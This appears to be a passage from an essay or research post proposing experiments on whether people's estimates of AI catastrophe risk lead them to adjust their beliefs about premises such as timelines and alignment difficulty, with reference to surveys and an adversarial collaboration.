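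A null result would also be ambiguous, because many AI researchers already know their p(doom), and it can influence their earlier answers even if they are asked for it last.

### Supplying only other people's estimates

The experiment proposed earlier, in which one message reports only how likely other people think a catastrophe is, would show whether participants change their beliefs about the premises when their own estimate changes. It can't by itself distinguish rationalisation from the reasonable backward inference in the Bayesian example. Varying the source would help. Some participants could see estimates from AI researchers, and others similar estimates from people who had never studied the subject.

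A reasonable person would revise the premises, T and A, much more in response to the researchers than to the uninformed group. If both sources changed C by the same amount, and T and A also changed equally in both cases, people would probably be fitting their premises to whatever estimate of C they had adopted. However, the uninformed group's estimates may not change C at all, and then we couldn't tell from the comparison whether people adjust T and A to fit a new estimate of C.

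After collecting the estimates, researchers could also show participants a strong argument for short timelines. As the Bayesian example shows, someone who had raised A only to explain the experts' worry should then lower it somewhat, while someone responding to a general feeling should raise it further. The prediction is less clear for people who think that short timelines make alignment harder, since they have a good reason to raise A.

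Another difficulty is that participants can guess the experts' reasons. A person who reads that AI researchers fear extinction may infer that the technology is advancing quickly. T would then rise directly, rather than through a change in the person's own estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

### Hiding where an argument leads

In a third test, people rate a premise, such as how likely a six-year trend is to continue for two more years, before they know what argument it supports. Weeks later, they rate the same premise as part of an argument that AGI is near. If unworried people now find it weaker and worried people find it stronger, the conclusion has influenced their view of the premise. Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, studied the related question of whether committing to a judgement of new evidence before seeing its result reduces bias.

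The later rating might differ simply because the step now concerns AI, where trends may be less reliable. A better design therefore varies the conclusion and keeps the subject the same. Ringel and colleagues describe such an experiment, in which participants decided whether to sacrifice one man to save a hundred people. Liberals refused to sacrifice a Black man for members of the New York Philharmonic, citing the principle that killing is never justified. They were more willing to sacrifice a white man for members of a Harlem jazz orchestra, and then rejected the principle.

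A study of AI beliefs could show half the participants a six-year trend in AI capabilities, used to argue that AGI is near, and the other half an equally steady trend in safety test results, used to argue that AI will remain controllable. Each participant would give only one rating, so no one would have an earlier answer to stay consistent with. It would be hard to find two trends that are equally good evidence for their conclusions.

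A more direct version shows people that their own estimates conflict. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to AI systems pursuing goals that their makers did not intend, and says that this would make catastrophe 50% likely. Their overall estimate of catastrophe should be at least 30%, but they put it at 5%. If they then raise it to 30%, they have reasoned from the premises to the conclusion. If they instead keep it at 5% and cut the first premise from 60% to 10%, they have worked backwards from the conclusion.

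The second response can be reasonable. Someone with good independent reasons to doubt a catastrophe, such as a long record of failed predictions of doom, also has reason to doubt any premise that makes one likely. The test shows which belief a person holds more firmly, but not whether they are right to do so.

### Indirect evidence on AI beliefs

No published experiment appears to have shown people only others' estimates of AI risk and then measured their belief in the premises. AI Impacts' survey comes closest, because it included an argument from expert opinion, but it had no questions about the premises. None of the AI studies described so far randomised the position of the question about catastrophe or hid an argument's implication from participants.

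Some people probably do not derive their estimates from detailed premises. Many of the experts in Field's survey barely knew the main ideas of AI safety, so they can hardly have based their risk estimates on those ideas. They may still have reasoned from simpler premises, such as that AGI is far away or that people can always switch an AI off.

Both camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave weight to their peers' views. This fits reverse inference, but it fits the reasonable updating in the Bayesian example equally well.

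Reverse inference requires people to change their premises to fit their probability of catastrophe. They may not do this even if they didn't derive the probability from the premises. There is almost no direct evidence of it for AI, and the few recorded cases where the two conflicted are slight evidence against it. When two sceptics in the collaboration noticed that their overall estimates did not fit their more specific forecasts, both changed their overall estimates.

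Both were sceptics who had volunteered for weeks of careful discussion, and neither had much to lose by changing a low estimate. Reverse inference seems more likely in people who have defended an estimate publicly for years. A test using only newcomers, who changed their estimates most at Kestin and Soares's event, could therefore miss reverse inference.
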